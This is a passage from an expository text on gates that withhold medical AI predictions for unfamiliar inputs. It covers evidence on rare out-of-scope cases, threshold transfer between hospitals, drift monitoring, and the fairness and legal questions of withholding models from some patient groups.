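A risk-coverage curve needs enough cases of every kind that matters, and out-of-scope inputs may be very rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out of scope, and a gate rejects 95% of out-of-scope inputs and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, the gate rejects 95 of the 100 that are out of scope and 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 1.9% of the 5,090 rejected inputs are out of scope.

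A radiologist reviewing the rejected films would see about 53 ordinary ones for every out-of-scope one and might soon stop taking the rejections seriously. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only five correct rejections. Cutting false rejections from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of rejections that are correct to about 16%, but the stricter threshold would probably miss more out-of-scope inputs.

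Tests with equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs hide this problem. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan evaluated their lung-scan detector on 140 lung-cancer scans and samples of up to 140 foreign ones, which is reasonable for a stable comparison of detectors. With 140 of each, a gate that catches 95% of foreign scans and rejects 5% of ordinary ones makes 133 correct rejections and 7 false ones, so 95% of its rejections are correct instead of 1.9%.

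Rarity also makes it hard to show that a gate misses few out-of-scope inputs. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in $n$ out-of-scope cases would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. The hospital therefore needs 59 out-of-scope cases with no misses. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is out of scope, it would have to collect about 59,000 consecutive inputs to find that many. This would take a department that reads 100 films a day more than a year and a half.

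Even a good gate would often fail this test, since a gate with a true miss rate of 3% has only about a 17% chance of no misses in 59 out-of-scope cases. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 93 out-of-scope cases, or about 93,000 inputs. Somebody also has to check the accepted inputs, because the misses are among them.

A hospital can shorten the test by deliberately adding foreign inputs, such as misfiled limb films or scans from a neighbouring hospital. It can collect 59 cases this way in an afternoon, but the result applies only to the kinds of input it thought to include. A gate is supposed to catch other kinds too, and no planned test can establish its miss rate for those.

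### Thresholds at a new hospital

A threshold chosen on one dataset can perform badly on another, as *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* (Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) shows. The researchers trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from a harmless enlargement of the lymph node that looks similar under the microscope. Their gate used a confidence score, which they obtained by running each network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. They treated large variation between the answers as a warning.

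The gate worked well on slides from the same mix of sources as the training slides. After it removed the 10% most uncertain slides, the system could find every lymphoma with about 2% false alarms. The team then trained networks only on slides from its own centre in Toulouse and tested them on slides that other laboratories had prepared. The AUROC for telling lymphoma from harmless tissue dropped from 1.0 to between 0.63 and 0.69. A threshold that removed at most 10% of predictions on internal slides removed more than half of predictions on external slides.

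A hospital might accept that many deferrals if the remaining predictions were reliable, but those that passed the threshold were no more accurate than the external predictions as a whole. The score had separated correct from incorrect predictions at the original centre but no longer did so at other centres. A laboratory could still have taken the jump in deferrals as a sign that the model did not suit its slides in general, even though the gate failed to identify the individual slides on which the model was right.

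These networks are old, and Syrykh and colleagues found that training on slides from several centres largely solved the problem. A similarity score might also have behaved differently from this confidence score. But a similarity gate could fail in the same way, because its threshold also comes from the development data.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) stresses that the guarantee behind a conformal threshold depends only on exchangeability. A new hospital with a different scanner usually breaks this assumption, because its films can be identified by their different contrast.

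Conformal prediction can fall far short of its guarantee when a model is used at a different hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied the method to five models for chronic kidney disease, giving each patient a set of possible answers that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. On held-out patients from the original data, the sets included the right answer for 80% to 98% of patients, depending on the model. On a small sample of records from another hospital, they included it for only 21% to 25%.

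Some thresholds still work in a new setting. *CARE* (2026) describes a conformal check for omissions in machine-written medical summaries. Its developers moved thresholds between collections of medical documents, and the result stayed within their 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had a large safety margin, which made up for most of the difference between collections. But a margin creates extra work for reviewers, and its guarantee no longer holds after the move, so *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for each new setting.

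Recalibrating a similarity gate's rejection rate is easy because it requires only local scans, not diagnoses. But a very small local sample is risky because the guaranteed rejection rate holds only on average over calibration sets, a limitation also stressed in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). With 19 calibration scans, a gate at the 5% level rejects any scan more unusual than all 19. The chance that it will reject more than 10% of ordinary scans is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. Halving the uncertainty in the rejection rate takes roughly four times as many scans.

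Measuring the model's error rate on the scans the gate accepts, called the selective error, is the most expensive part of the test. If the selective error is around 5%, a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for about 460 accepted patients to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. The hospital would have to collect new diagnoses whenever a change of scanner or patients makes the old ones unrepresentative.

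### Measuring error by similarity

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* proposes measuring a model's performance separately at different levels of similarity during an ordinary test at another hospital. When a model does worse there, the usual summary doesn't show whether the model is bad or the patients are different.

The team tried it on Dutch patients who had a new aortic valve inserted through a blood vessel or a small incision, a procedure for people at high risk from open surgery. The data came from the five hospitals with the most patients and covered 10,693 people, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. In each of five rounds, the team built a simple risk model on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. The similarity score came from an autoencoder, which a developer can train and then share with other hospitals without sharing patient records. That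 would make the test practical for a hospital that buys a model.

They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival). In all five rounds, error rose as patients became less similar to the development data. At Hospital 4, it rose slowly across most of the range, then jumped among the most dissimilar tenth of patients. They also split each hospital's patients at a similarity threshold that 90% of development patients would pass. The dissimilar group had markedly higher error at all five hospitals.

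This is some of the best evidence for similarity gates on patients' records, because it shows error rising with dissimilarity within each hospital. The Brier score somewhat exaggerates the rise, because it tends to increase with the death rate, and dissimilar patients may be sicker. If 3% of a group die and the model gives everyone a 3% risk, the score is 0.029. If 10% die and the model gives everyone a 10% risk, the score is 0.09, although the model is equally uninformative in both groups. But the team also found differences between similar and dissimilar patients when it used AUROC, which is less sensitive to the death rate.

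A gate would lower selective error at all five hospitals, but whether a hospital should rely on one depends on how many dissimilar patients it has. The team considers the model usable with a gate at Hospitals 2 and 3, where the dissimilar group was small. It recommends adapting the model to the dissimilar patients at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where that group was large and a gate would leave many of the intended patients without a prediction.

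Hospital 5 also had a problem that similarity could not explain. Reweighting each hospital's patients to match the characteristics of the development data removed or narrowed the performance gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but a clear gap remained at Hospital 5. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and reweighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with the same recorded characteristics apparently had a different risk of dying there. The gate would accept these patients, so the prediction errors could be found only by checking outcomes.

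### Silent running and labels

A hospital can gather much of this evidence before the model affects any patient. In a silent run, the software records the model's answer, the similarity score and the gate's decision for every case, but clinicians don't see them. The COMPOSER team tested its later system this way. A few weeks are usually enough to measure the local deferral rate and to see whether the department has enough staff to handle the deferred cases.

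A silent run also provides both error rates in the break-even comparison. The model answers every case, including those the gate would defer, and clinicians decide every case without its help, so the hospital can compare the two on the deferred cases. The hospital needs a reference diagnosis independent of both, such as one from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts. If it treats the clinician's reading as the truth, the clinician's error rate is zero by definition, and every deferral appears to be an improvement.

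Sampling deferred and accepted cases separately makes better use of labels than sampling all cases at random. If the gate defers 5% of cases, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 deferrals. If a hospital instead labels 200 deferred and 200 accepted cases, it can estimate a 30% error rate among the deferred cases to within about 6 percentage points and a 5% error rate among the accepted cases to within about 3. It can then weight the two error rates by each group's share of all cases to get the overall rate.

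Labels from routine care are easier to get but can mislead, because a test result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied this problem with a model built at one intensive care unit and applied at three others. The units differed both in their patients and in which patients they tested. Methods that corrected for only one of these differences could give wrong estimates of how well the model worked.

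A gate could create a similar bias. After it goes live, doctors may order more tests for deferred patients because they can't rely on a model prediction for them. The hospital would then find more of the model's errors among deferred patients than among accepted ones, so the gate would appear to work even if the true error rates were equal. Giving the same tests to random samples of both groups avoids this bias.

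### Randomising the gate

Switching the gate on or off at random while the model keeps running is a better test than a silent run or a before-and-after comparison like the COMPOSER study. A silent run cannot show how clinicians react to the gate, and a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the gate's effect.

The most efficient trial randomises only the cases that fail the similarity check. The clinician sees the model's answer for half of them, and the gate withholds it for the other half. Suppose withholding the answer would cut the final error rate on these cases from 30% to 20%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 590 such cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of films fail the check, it would take about 12,000 films to find them. If the hospital instead randomised all patients and compared overall error rates, the same benefit would lower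 the rate only from, say, 10% to 9.5%, and the trial would need about 110,000 films.

A trial that randomises individual patients would miss some effects. Nurses might respond faster to all sepsis alerts once a gate removes many false ones, but in this trial the same nurses would care for both groups and see the same mixture of alerts. A hospital would have to randomise whole wards, or weeks, to have the gate on or off to measure that benefit. Such a trial needs more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. In either trial, the hospital should count missed treatments and waiting times as well as wrong answers, since withholding answers can reduce errors but lead to more missed treatments or longer waits.

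Randomising whether the gate is on is easiest to justify when a clinician examines every patient anyway, because the only difference is then whether the clinician sees the model's answer. If a hospital would otherwise act on the model's answers without review, switching off the gate extends this to unfamiliar cases. The hospital could have an expert check those answers before anyone acts on them, but the test would then be closer to a silent run, in which the model's answers don't affect care.

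### Monitoring and updates

A gate that passes these tests can stop working later. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the British regulator. They use "drift" for any change that makes new data differ from the data behind a model, and they distinguish three kinds:

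| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Would a similarity gate react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs | A scanner update alters the images | Often, if the score registers the change |
| Target drift | How common the outcomes are | A pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia | Only if the mix of inputs changes too |
| Concept drift | The link between inputs and outcomes | New criteria change who counts as having a disease | Not if the inputs stay the same |

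The last column is inferred from how the scores work. For the first row, Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening program that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the program had not changed. A similarity gate's deferral rate might have risen on the first day after the update.

A hospital that tracks its deferral rate needs to know how much the rate varies by chance. If a department reads 1,000 films a day and the gate normally defers 5%, the daily number will usually fall between about 30 and 70 by chance alone, so a day with 100 deferrals needs an explanation. In practice the limits should be somewhat wider, because several films may come from one patient and the mix of patients varies over the week. Slow changes are harder to see in daily counts, so the department should also compare monthly rates.

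If a hospital automatically resets the threshold so that the gate always defers 5% of recent cases, the workload stays predictable, but staff can no longer use the deferral rate to detect a change in the inputs. If staff can't handle more deferrals, the hospital could separately track what the rate would have been at the original threshold.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting a warning level and a higher action level in advance, based on how much harm a change could do. A sudden, large change in a triage system may justify suspending the system, while a slow, small change may need only closer monitoring. They also advise checking whether the model's performance has actually fallen before looking for causes in the patients, the equipment and the way staff assign diagnoses. A rise in deferrals can be harmless, and a flat deferral rate doesn't rule out concept drift, so a hospital still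 has to label a sample of cases regularly. Rotalinti and colleagues list detecting drift reliably with few or delayed labels among the unsolved problems.

A successful model can also distort the data used to monitor it. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients earlier, some of those patients will never develop the signs that would have confirmed the alert, so a correct alert may look like a false alarm. Rotalinti and colleagues note that such a system can simultaneously change patients' measurements, doctors' test orders and the link between the two.

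Updating the model can break a gate that uses the model's own features. The new version may represent the same images differently, so the developer has to recompute the reference features and the threshold. The developer also has to retest the score, because *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs depends strongly on the model's training. Higher accuracy on familiar images did not reliably come with better detection.

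US rules allow a manufacturer to agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the plan covers the intended changes, how the manufacturer will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The plan could treat the gate and the model as one unit. A hospital can add its own check by keeping a fixed set of labelled local cases, including some the gate accepted, some it deferred, and some chosen to be unlike the training data, and running the old and new versions on the set before switching. If the new version accepts cases that the old one deferred, the hospital can check how many of them the new model gets right.

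## Withholding a model from some patients: fairness and responsibility

The last premise of the safety argument is that a gate's benefits outweigh the delay, workload and exclusion it causes. Even if they do overall, these burdens may fall mostly on one group. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, 900 from a group that is common in the training data and 100 from a group that is rare in it. The gate defers 45 patients from the common group and 40 from the rare one, so a tenth of the patients account for nearly half of the deferrals. If the model would have been correct for 80% of the deferred patients in the common group and 70% of those in the rare group, the gate withholds a correct answer from 4% of the common group and 28% of the rare group.

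If the deferred patients wait three weeks for a specialist, the rare group gets slower care because the developers had few records of people like them.

### The argument for selective deployment

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend withholding a model from some patients. They consider a developer whose model works well for most people but badly or unpredictably for an underrepresented group. The developer can delay the model until it works for everyone, release it for everyone now, or release it only for the groups on which it performs well. They call the last option selective deployment.

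Their first case is a model from the University of Cambridge that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women and no men. About one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women who do, and men with the disease are 35% more likely to die of it than women with the disease. Hormonal and other differences make it hard to apply predictions for women to men.

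Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that the Cambridge team was right to release the model for women only. Women with breast cancer have an urgent claim to better predictions. Men keep the care they already had, so they are no worse off. A version for both sexes, built on very few male records, could have given men harmful advice and might also have been less accurate for women. Delaying the release would have "levelled down", denying many women a benefit without helping men.

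The case for withholding a model from some patients depends largely on the claim that they are no worse off, which is true only if their care stays the same. If a hospital employs fewer specialists once software handles most patients, those the model excludes may wait longer than they did before.

The second, harder case concerns DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions that Google released in 2021 to users of all skin tones in Europe. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned people get melanoma for every dark-skinned person who does, and dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and have worse outcomes. The published training set for the app's model had 16,530 samples covering 26 conditions, but only 46 came from people with the darkest of six standard skin types. The validation set had one such sample out of 4,146. Google said it gathered more data before the launch,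 but there is no public information on how well the app works in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask what Google should have done if the app helped light-skinned users and harmed dark-skinned ones.

The app differs from the breast cancer case because injustice may partly explain the gap in its data. Dark-skinned patients have had less access to care, and research abuses gave many of them reason to distrust medical studies. Restricting the app to light skin might then look like turning people away from an emergency room because of their race. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing its policy, but no policy can immediately produce an accurate model without the missing data. They admit that the distinction is not clear-cut, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect it. They also note that Google,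 unlike the Cambridge researchers, could presumably afford to collect it.

Their conclusion depends on whether the app does dark-skinned users more good than harm. If it gives them many false alarms but still gets more of their cancers treated, the company should release it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group. If it does them more harm than good, there is a strong argument for releasing it only to light-skinned users while the company urgently collects the missing data.

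They use the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View to explain why a disadvantaged group should not always come first. On this view, a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that DermAssist benefits light-skinned users that much.

Selective deployment also comes with duties to the excluded patients. Developers should tell them why the model excludes them and when they can expect that to change. Researchers should urgently gather the missing data. Health services should make human diagnosis easier and cheaper for excluded groups, train clinicians to assess more diverse patients, and consider ordering further tests for these groups at a lower level of suspicion. Regulators should hold companies to their plans, and governments should pay where private firms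 cannot. A company can release a restricted model long before anyone has done any of this, so the argument for selective deployment is much weaker where nobody enforces these duties.

### From groups to individual patients

Vandersluis and Savulescu mainly discuss excluding whole groups. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024), a comment article that Vandersluis co-wrote, applies the idea to individual patients. It argues that the patients for whom a model is unreliable may not match the usual categories of sex, age or ethnicity, and may belong to several overlapping groups. It concludes that the system should decide for each patient whether clinicians can trust the prediction.

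Goetz and colleagues describe two ways to decide which patients a model should be withheld from. A developer can write down the criteria used to select the training data and reject patients whose data does not meet them. Or the developer can reject patients based on the model's own uncertainty or the output of a second model, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Goetz and colleagues point out that medical researchers already exclude people informally, for example by dropping records with "too many" missing values, and that the cutoff varies greatly between studies. Others could at least inspect an explicit rule.

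Excluding patients individually avoids some of the unfairness of excluding a whole group. A dark-skinned patient whose photograph the model can read well might pass a gate, but a rule based on skin colour would exclude that patient regardless. But individual exclusion is harder to see. A man knows that a model for women excludes him, and he can object. If a gate defers 40% of one ethnic group, each deferral is a separate technical decision, and nobody will notice the pattern unless the hospital counts deferrals by group.

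Goetz and colleagues also warn that a selection method can fail in the same way, and on the same patients, as the model it guards. They therefore recommend always involving a human when the output directly affects a patient. They aim to inform the debate about selective deployment, not to advocate it.

Vandersluis and Savulescu share the technical doubt and draw a stricter conclusion. If there is no workable way to identify the patients a model would harm, they favour delaying the model until it works reasonably well for those patients. Several of the gates described earlier would fail this standard. For example, the brain-scan score of Lotfi and colleagues barely distinguished tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa from the training data. If a model were unreliable for such patients, a gate using that score would not protect them, and Vandersluis and Savulescu's argument would support delaying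 the model.

### Exclusion that follows existing disadvantage

A similarity score measures how unusual a patient is relative to a dataset, and datasets contain fewer people from groups with poor access to care. *FairOD* (2020) warns that software that flags unusual cases for audits can flag people merely because they belong to a statistical minority. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) found that existing detectors were better at identifying skin images as foreign when the skin was dark, probably because the training sets contained so little dark skin. If detectors also flag dark skin more often when the disease is familiar, dark-skinned patients will get more needless deferrals.

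Gates on patient records may have the same effect. A gate like COMPOSER's can flag records with many missing values as unusual, and people who rarely see a doctor tend to have such records.

Goetz and colleagues consider this the main ethical risk of selecting patients. They distinguish biological differences such as sex, which may justify different treatment, from social ones, where exclusion may repeat past marginalisation. The two are often hard to separate. Skin colour, for example, changes how a melanoma looks, but social history helps to explain why the training data contains so few melanomas on dark skin.

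Deferral doesn't always fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a confidence gate on models that track what school students know. With the gate set to defer 20% of cases, deferral rates were 19% to 22% for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. But rates rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. According to the paper, equal rates across year groups would require a separate threshold for each.

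Developers can also build fairness into the detector. FairOD is designed to flag similar shares of each group without using group membership when it makes a decision. But equal deferral rates may be the wrong aim for a medical gate, because they can give patients in a rare group equal access to a model that is less accurate for them. In the 1,000-patient example, deferring 8.5% of both groups would keep the total number of deferrals the same but return about 31 patients in the rare group to the model. If the model's error rate on them is 30%, about nine would get a wrong answer.

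Vandersluis and Savulescu would accept the unequal rates and compensate the excluded group with better human care. This works only if the human care is good, and clinicians may also have seen few melanomas on dark skin. Each group therefore needs its own break-even comparison between clinician and model.

### Wider gaps among the accepted patients

A gate can also harm a group through the cases it accepts. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence gates on five datasets of images and text. Deferring more cases raised average accuracy on all five, but it often barely improved accuracy for the group on which the model was worst, and sometimes lowered it.

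An answer's margin is the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A confidence gate withholds answers whose margins are close to zero. Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those in a small group have the same spread but a mean of −0.5. Without a gate, the model is right for about 84% of the large group and 31% of the small one. If the gate accepts only answers with a confidence above 1, accuracy rises to about 96% in the large group but falls to about 18% in the small one, because the small group's confident answers are wrong more often than its doubtful ones.

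Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, stricter gating raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Even a group whose accuracy rises can fall further behind other groups. On a language task, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

One of the datasets Jones and colleagues used contained 156,848 chest X-rays, some of which showed fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid through a tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device, including those not yet diagnosed or treated. Jones and colleagues compared the gate with a hypothetical one that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across patients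 regardless of group. At every threshold, the real gate did substantially worse for the group with the worst results.

These experiments used only confidence scores. A similarity gate might not widen the gaps in the same way, but it might not close them either. A film with fluid and no tube doesn't look unusual, so a similarity gate would probably accept it and leave the error uncorrected.

They propose making the model equally accurate across groups before adding the gate. When they trained models to reduce the error of whichever group had the highest error, gating improved accuracy for every group. This training requires developers to know each training patient's group. Its benefits may also not last when the model is used elsewhere, since *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that models with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on their original data were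 often no longer the best on new data.

More recent work addresses the problem but does not settle it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites methods that balance deferrals across groups, but argues that researchers usually check fairness only for broad categories and can miss smaller subgroups. It proposes declining a case only when the data contradicts both possible answers, so that a group's small size alone does not cause deferral. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the standard fairness benchmarks in medical imaging leave out deferral. A hospital that wants to know how a gate affects different groups will probably have to compare their deferral rates, selective error and final diagnoses itself.

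### Correct answers withheld

In the 1,000-patient example, the model would have been right about 28 of the 40 deferred patients in the rare group. These patients could reasonably object that a gate meant to protect them withheld a tool that would have helped. Their objection is strongest where nobody is available to read the film instead.

Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest giving underrepresented patients the prediction, rather than withholding it, along with a warning about its accuracy for people like them. Estimating that accuracy requires enough data from similar patients, and a shortage of such data is what makes a group underrepresented. DermAssist's validation set had only one sample of the darkest skin type, which is too few to estimate accuracy for patients with that skin type.

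Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, also favour warnings, on legal grounds. They compare withholding uncertain predictions with showing them under a yellow flag. When predictions are withheld, some people get a decision informed by the model, while others depend on whichever official handles their case. If uncertainty is higher for some groups, their predictions are withheld more often. A flag keeps the prediction available and puts everyone through the same process.

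Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that flags may not lead to better decisions. A busy official may follow the model despite the flag, or take the flag as a reason to overrule a favourable prediction. A hospital could find the break-even error rate for its own clinicians, as in the Serengeti experiment. It could then show predictions with a warning for kinds of case where the model's error rate is below that level, and withhold them where it is above.

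### A weaker reason to collect the missing data

A company that can sell a model for the majority has less reason to pay for data on everyone else. Each additional record from a rare group costs more, and fewer customers share that cost. Vandersluis and Savulescu raise this problem themselves. They want regulators to check that a staggered release has a good scientific reason, and that the company carries out its plan for the excluded groups within a reasonable time. The rules for medical devices described earlier impose no such timetable.

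The best argument for delay is that a company that can't sell its model until it works for dark skin has a strong incentive to collect images of dark skin. On its own, delay does nothing for excluded patients, which is why Vandersluis and Savulescu call it levelling down. Their comparison mostly treats the missing data as a fixed obstacle, which is more plausible for male breast cancer than for a common disease. They warn against extending their conclusions to diseases such as diabetes, which disproportionately affects darker-skinned people and offers plenty of opportunities to collect data.

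Gates could help fill gaps in the training data, since each deferral identifies a patient whom the data covers poorly, and a clinician then supplies a diagnosis. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that DermAssist appears to refer doubtful images to a human reviewer, and that such referrals could provide more diverse data. They also compare a service that relies heavily on hidden referrals to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person inside.

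Some groups will always be too small to train a model on. For these groups, Vandersluis and Savulescu prioritize preventing unsafe use, even if that means relying on human care permanently.

### Digital Similarity Analysis

Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes a voluntary tool for selective deployment called Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA). Coleman directs health-care AI work at the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy think tank. Before a device reads a patient's image, DSA would compare the image with those the manufacturer used to train and test the device. If the image is an outlier, the physician could choose not to use the device, seek confirmation of its answer, or use it with less confidence.

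Coleman argues that demographic labels don't reliably indicate whether a device will work. The images in a diverse training set may still look much alike, so an unusual patient can be at risk even if the data includes many people of the patient's age, sex and race. A patient from a rare group may also have an image that the device handles well. DSA would also detect differences between scanners and between technicians, which demographic summaries omit.

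The score would combine four measurements:

- how similar the image is to the training data as a whole
- what percentage of training images are highly similar to it
- how similar it is to the testing data as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image

Coleman would give the testing data more weight, because it shows whether the device works, while outsiders cannot tell how much each training image influenced the device. The score would then depend more on a patient's similarity to the tested cases, which is arguably the most useful meaning of "in scope". But the formula doesn't include whether the device read those cases correctly, so a patient could score highly by resembling test images that the device got wrong. A more informative report would give the device's error rate on the patient's closest test cases, which the manufacturer already has the data to calculate.

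Going by the DermAssist figures, a patient with the darkest skin type who closely resembled all 46 training samples of that type, and no others, would be highly similar to just 0.28% of the training set. The second measurement would give this patient a low score because the skin type is rare in the training set, even if 46 examples were enough for the device to learn from. The fourth could be too favourable, because the patient might closely match the single validation sample of that type, although one case is almost no evidence of accuracy. Coleman gives no weights for the measurements, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

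Coleman proposes that DSA use a general comparison of visible features, because copying the device's own features would reveal trade secrets and require custom work for every device. He lists existing algorithms that might serve, including one that compares brightness and contrast and another made for radiology images. One advantage of a general comparison is that it can detect differences that the device's network discards. The eye-surgery team's gate, for example, worked well with features from a network trained on everyday photographs. But a general comparison will also react to differences that don't affect the device, and may miss subtle ones that do. Only tests against the device's errors can show how often each happens.

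Nobody has published such tests. Coleman acknowledges that researchers still need to establish the thresholds empirically, and that an outlier flag does not predict that the device will fail. The physician would learn only that the manufacturer's data contains few images like this one. The physician could reasonably be more cautious, but would not know how much less to trust the answer.

Coleman compares DSA with three alternatives. Most of the weaknesses listed for the first three come from him, and the last row reflects the problems described above.

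| Response | What it checks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent certification | Accuracy on new cases with known diagnoses | Measures errors | Expensive, soon out of date, and not specific to one patient |
| Training-data assessment | Size and diversity of the training data | Needs no new patient data | Diverse data does not guarantee accuracy for each group |
| Physician review | The patient's characteristics against the manufacturer's description of its data | Cheap and specific to the patient | Doctors may not read the description, and it may be vague |
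| Digital Similarity Analysis | The patient's image against training and testing images | Automatic, specific to the patient, and keeps the data confidential | Does not measure errors and has no tested thresholds |

Some of DSA's claimed advantages are uncertain. Coleman rates its consistency as high because it relies on an algorithm, but an algorithm can be consistently wrong. He also says that DSA, unlike certification, doesn't require collecting real-world patient data. That may be true once it is running, but setting the thresholds will require such data, and he suggests a pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million veterans.

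He also expects DSA to be affordable for rural hospitals because a vendor could sell the same software to everyone. The licence may well be cheap, but the comparison leaves out the burden of deferral. A rural hospital with older scanners may get more outlier flags than the large centres that supplied the training data, and it has fewer specialists to deal with them.

Coleman believes that DSA would not need FDA approval, because it assesses whether a device is suitable and makes no diagnosis. This is open to dispute, since US medical device law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

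His case for doing something is stronger than his case for DSA in particular. He cites a study of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only about half of which had reported clinical performance studies by then. Any check on unusual patients would be a substitute for the missing tests, though it may look attractive when manufacturers have tested a device so little.

### The case for local validation

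The main alternative is for each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that researchers overemphasize models that work everywhere. They suggest asking whether a model is useful in a particular place, and when and why it works there.

Futoma and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a large hospital builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there, but it performs poorly when a rural partner hospital adopts it. The model learned its rules under the large hospital's programme to control antibiotic use, and the rural hospital has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues conclude that the large hospital should keep using the model and the rural hospital should not.

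A similarity gate might miss this problem because the two hospitals' records could look alike, but checking the predictions against actual infections would reveal it. Futoma and colleagues also recommend asking whether a model relies on variables that hospitals record differently, and monitoring for changes in patients and practice. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) goes further, calling for hospitals to repeat local validation regularly instead of relying on a one-time test elsewhere.

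Some recent evidence supports local models as well as local tests. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that, for predicting outcomes in intensive care, simpler models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. A hospital's typical patients are also less likely to be outliers for a model trained on its own data.

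Local validation has its own fairness problem, because it favours hospitals with good records and people to analyse them. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that global health inequity may deepen if regions with little data continue to be underrepresented. A clinic without past diagnoses on file can't validate a model locally, and training data tends to leave out such clinics too.

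Local validation may not protect unusual patients, even at a hospital where the model usually works. If a hospital tests a model on 500 patients and two have a particular bone disease, the test provides almost no evidence of how the model will perform on the next patient who has it. It makes sense to validate first, since a gate cannot fix a model that is wrong about typical patients, and then to use a gate for patients whom the validation sample did not cover.

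### Who should set the threshold

A manufacturer knows the model and its data, while a hospital knows its patients, its staff and how long a deferred patient will wait, so neither is well placed to choose the similarity threshold alone. The choice also involves a value judgement about how many patients may lose a correct answer to spare one patient a wrong one. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and the patients at risk of exclusion have a strong claim to be heard.

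Using a single threshold for everyone can affect groups unequally. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 133 disease models and traced differences between groups to the decision threshold they share. That threshold is the cutoff for calling an image positive, but a gate's threshold could create differences in the same way if similarity scores run lower in one group.

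Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions may cause such a disadvantage. To justify it, an organisation would have to show that withholding reduces errors and that less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model, using separate thresholds for groups or showing a warning, would not be enough.

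Their examples are consumer credit and predictions of reoffending, and the scores measure confidence. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital's similarity gate, since the Act also covers services to the public, but no court decision they discuss involves such a gate. A hospital also has to be careful with separate thresholds, because a threshold that depends directly on race may count as direct discrimination, which generally has no justification defence. Excluding children is simpler, because the Act does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination in services.

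Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In a 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found a breach because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was. By this reasoning, a public hospital should ask for deferral and error rates by race and sex before it buys a gated model. Manufacturers may not have these figures, since fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations in the study of 903 devices that Coleman cites gave results by sex.

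### Who answers for a wrong decision

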